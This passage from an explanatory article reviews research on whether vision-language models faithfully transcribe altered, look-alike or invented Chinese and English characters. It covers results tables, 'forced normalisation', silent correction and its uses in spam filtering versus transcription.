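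Spammers could use such shapes only in images, because Unicode has no code points for them. The test also contains no look-alikes such as 比 and 此, so its scores do not predict how often a model would miss an ordinary substitution. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Characters that don't exist

A model can also replace a strange shape with a normal character without any sign that it has done so. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) found this in handwriting from students' essays. Some of the students' mistakes were invented characters, for example with a missing stroke. Others were real characters used in the wrong place, such as 的 for 地, two grammatical particles with the same pronunciation.

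The researchers gave nine models three tasks:

| Task | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find invented characters | 526 | Most models had F1 scores below 2 out of 100; Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4o did slightly better |
| Find misused characters | 488 | GPT-4o and the Qwen models scored around 5; Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 led |
| Correct the mistakes | 824 | Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and InternVL3-8B corrected 10% or more exactly |

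People with at least a master's degree were almost perfect at finding invented characters. However, only about 40 of the 1,000 questions they answered would have tested this, because the questions were sampled from the whole benchmark, which also covers subjects such as chemistry.

In one example, a student had written malformed characters, but the models wrote the normal ones, 推 and 荐, which together mean "recommend". Li and colleagues call this forced normalisation. In other cases, a model marked a correctly written character as invented, or misread a character and continued with an unrelated phrase about a grill plate.

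Failure to recognise the characters does not explain all of the near-zero scores. One model answered that it could not analyse the image, and another gave a whole sentence where the answer format required a single character. A model that answers in text can flag or describe invented characters but cannot copy them, because they have no code points.

### Copying or rewriting

A test with real characters avoids this problem, because an exact copy is always possible. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) built such a test for *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, using web pages in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters, printed each altered text as a clean page and asked 15 systems to transcribe it. The altered text counted as the right answer, so restoring the original was an error.

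The systems included vision-language models and two traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which identify characters with little or no knowledge of language. The table shows some results for the 500 Chinese pages. Each page had one version with look-alikes and another with random common characters.

| System | Character error rate, unaltered | Change with look-alikes | Change with random characters |
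|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.5% | −0.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | +0.6 points | +0.4 points |
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 5.5% | +0.3 points | +0.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.8% | +2.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | +2.7 points | +2.5 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0% | +5.0 points | +6.1 points |

Lee and colleagues conclude that traditional OCR is the most faithful in all three languages and that general vision-language models are the least. The Chinese figures don't fit that ranking, because six vision-language models, three of them general, lost less accuracy than Tesseract, a traditional OCR system, when averaged over both kinds of change.

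The Chinese results also provide little evidence that the models used shape to restore the original characters. If they had, look-alikes should have caused more errors than random characters, which offer no visual clue to the original. Look-alikes caused more errors in seven of the 14 systems and fewer in the other seven. GPT-5.4 mini's extra errors might be corrections from context or ordinary misreadings of text that no longer made sense.

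For English, the researchers counted an error as a silent correction if the output matched the word as it was before being altered. When the letters of a word were out of order, 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors on altered words were silent corrections, compared with none of Tesseract's or Gemini 3 Flash's. The paper describes the 27% as a share of all altered words, but the model got only 3% of those wrong, so it silently corrected fewer than 1% of them.

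Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered English words also rose, from 0.4% to 2.9%, when other words on the page contained look-alike letters. A spammer who disguises a few words in an image might therefore make a model misread the others too.

### Did the model see the difference?

A model that transcribes 科此 as 科比 may have failed to recognise 此, or it may have recognised 此 and replaced it because 科比 was more likely. Both errors produce the same output, but failed recognition calls for sharper images or a better image network, while a change of instructions might prevent the replacement.

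Lee and colleagues found evidence of the second in English. They altered and highlighted one word on each of 500 pages, then asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model gave the original word in 6.0% of cases with look-alike letters, 4.9% with reordered letters and none with random letters. It gave the pixels of a reordered word up to twice as much attention as those of the original, so the alteration had affected its processing. Yet in one analysis, 19 of the 20 reordered words that the model corrected came from the quarter of cases in which the alteration had changed its final internal vector the least.

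When the prompt warned of errors and told the model not to fix them, look-alike letters raised word errors by 1.33 points instead of 2.05. A model that could not distinguish the letters would not have improved. The warning also raised errors on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. None of these checks covered Chinese. A Chinese version could show a model 此 by itself and then in 科此的精神. If the model reads 此 correctly alone but writes 比 in the sentence, it can recognise the character and is correcting it.

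The fused idioms are a different kind of failure. The models mostly could not recover the intended characters, although readers could, so correction would have been useful there.

### When a silent correction is useful

Turning 科此 into 科比 is often the right result for a spam filter, but a wrong correction can mislead it, as with TextShield's restoration step. A filter that receives both an exact copy of the text and a restored version can compare them and send doubtful cases to a person.

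In a transcript, the same correction is an error, and it is hard to notice because the result reads well. Lee and colleagues mention legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts as cases that need a literal copy. When a teacher uses a model to find mistakes in an essay, the model may remove them before anyone sees them. Context may also fail to reveal that a surname or a drug name is wrong.

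Lee and colleagues recommend traditional OCR, or a carefully chosen specialised model, when an exact copy matters. For Chinese, however, a program that does not rewrite the text may still be the worse choice. On the pages with look-alike characters, Tesseract got about 6% of characters wrong, while Gemini 3 Flash got little more than 1%.
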